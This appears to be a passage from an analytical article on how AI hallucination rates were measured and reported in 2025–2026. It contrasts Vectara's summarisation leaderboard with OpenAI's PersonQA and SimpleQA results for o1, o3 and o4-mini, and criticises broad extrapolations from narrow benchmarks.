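Ulanoff's own article gives a reason to doubt that. He asked several chatbots about his career, which LinkedIn and Wikipedia describe in detail, and reports errors from three of the five models he names. OpenAI's o3-mini, for instance, said he worked at TechRepublic instead of TechRadar. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini had a hallucination rate of 0.8% on the leaderboard. One question about one person can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a model can do very well on summaries and still get a simple biography wrong.

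In *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen also applies a figure from one task to another. He defines a hallucination as false information that an AI presents as true, but he measures the trend with Vectara's leaderboard, which counts unfaithful statements. Across 72 models with known release dates, he found that rates were falling by about three percentage points a year. A straight line through the data reaches zero in February 2027.

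The same line would give a rate of −3% a year later, so it can't describe what happens as rates get close to zero. Nielsen warns that the line isn't a true prediction and that the last errors will be hard to remove. But he still expects hallucinations to become insignificant in most fields by about 2027, and results on short summaries can't support a forecast that broad.

Nielsen also cites a study in which 29% of the literature references GPT-4 supplied were made up. In August 2025, GPT-4's rate on summaries was 1.8% on the leaderboard, about one sixteenth as high. Someone who used the lower figure to decide whether to check GPT-4's references would be badly misled.

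When Vectara published its first results in 2023, researchers warned that hallucination rates could be higher on other tasks. IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025), a blog post that relays a New York Times report, quotes Vectara's chief executive, Amr Awadallah, as saying that AI models "will always hallucinate". Several leading models had hallucination rates above 10% on the harder leaderboard that Vectara introduced in late 2025.

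The old leaderboard showed that, by early 2025, one automatic judge found something added or changed in fewer than 2% of some models' summaries of mostly short texts. This figure was useful to a company that wanted short documents summarised, but the public couldn't learn from it how often a chatbot's answers were false.

### Reports that hallucinations were getting worse

Weeks after Ulanoff wrote that hallucinations were dropping, many headlines reported the opposite. In April 2025, OpenAI published test results for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, its set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1, and o4-mini three times as often. The New York Times reported in May that AI was becoming more powerful while its hallucinations were getting worse. The Week's headline, *AI hallucinations are getting worse*, applied this to AI in general.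 Salesforce, which sells AI products to businesses, repeated that newer systems hallucinate more than older ones, "at rates as high as 79% in some tests".

The 79% was o4-mini's result on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

o4-mini is a smaller model, and OpenAI had expected it to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. Comparing it with o1 mixes the effect of size with the effect of being newer. The fairer comparison is between o1 and o3, whose hallucination rate was seven points higher.

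Tim Sanders, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School and a vice president at the software marketplace G2, disputed the Times report. He argued in the Axios article *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) that a reasoning model hallucinates more because "it's going to take more swings at the plate". OpenAI had given much the same explanation.

On both PersonQA and SimpleQA, o3 gave more correct answers than o1, but most of its extra answers were wrong. For every 100 questions on PersonQA, o3 attempted about 29 more than o1, with 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. On SimpleQA, it attempted nine more, with two more correct and seven more wrong. If a correct answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts one, o3 scored lower than o1 on both tests, at 26 against 31 on PersonQA and −2 against 3 on SimpleQA. Users who would rather get no answer than a wrong one had good reason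 to consider o3 worse than o1.

The Times also cited evidence from outside OpenAI. IEEE ComSoc repeats the newspaper's figures from Vectara's leaderboard, where OpenAI and Google had brought their rates down to 1% or 2%. The rate was 6.8% for o3 and 14.3% for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models were summarising supplied texts, so a greater willingness to answer questions from memory can't explain the higher rates.

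Still, a few models from two companies don't establish a trend for AI as a whole, or even for reasoning models. Nielsen had looked at the same leaderboard and suggested that reasoning seemed to reduce hallucinations, because o3-mini did so well. The three reasoning models had rates of 0.8%, 6.8% and 14.3%, which vary too much for any one model to represent the group.

Researchers also disagreed about what caused the higher rates. Laura Perez-Beltrachini of the University of Edinburgh told the Times that models trained to focus on one task start to forget others. Another theory was that a model can make a mistake at each step of its reasoning, and the mistakes add up. In its system card, OpenAI called for more research. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told the Times that hallucinations were not "inherently more prevalent in reasoning models" and that the company was working to reduce the rates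 for o3 and o4-mini.

The comparison also depends on which older model is used. When OpenAI reran SimpleQA without web access for GPT-5's release in August 2025, it reported hallucination rates of 46% for o3 and 52% for the older GPT-4o. On typical ChatGPT prompts with browsing, the two models' error rates per claim were almost equal, so someone who switched from GPT-4o to o3 would have seen about the same share of false claims on average, not the doubling that PersonQA showed between o1 and o3.

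The rise didn't continue with GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model. Its thinking version made far fewer errors than o3 on those ChatGPT prompts. By May 2026, the discussion had shifted to whether lower rates were enough. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), Dan Klein, a UC Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, was not reassured by the fall in hallucinations and compared the remaining problem to an iceberg that is mostly under water.
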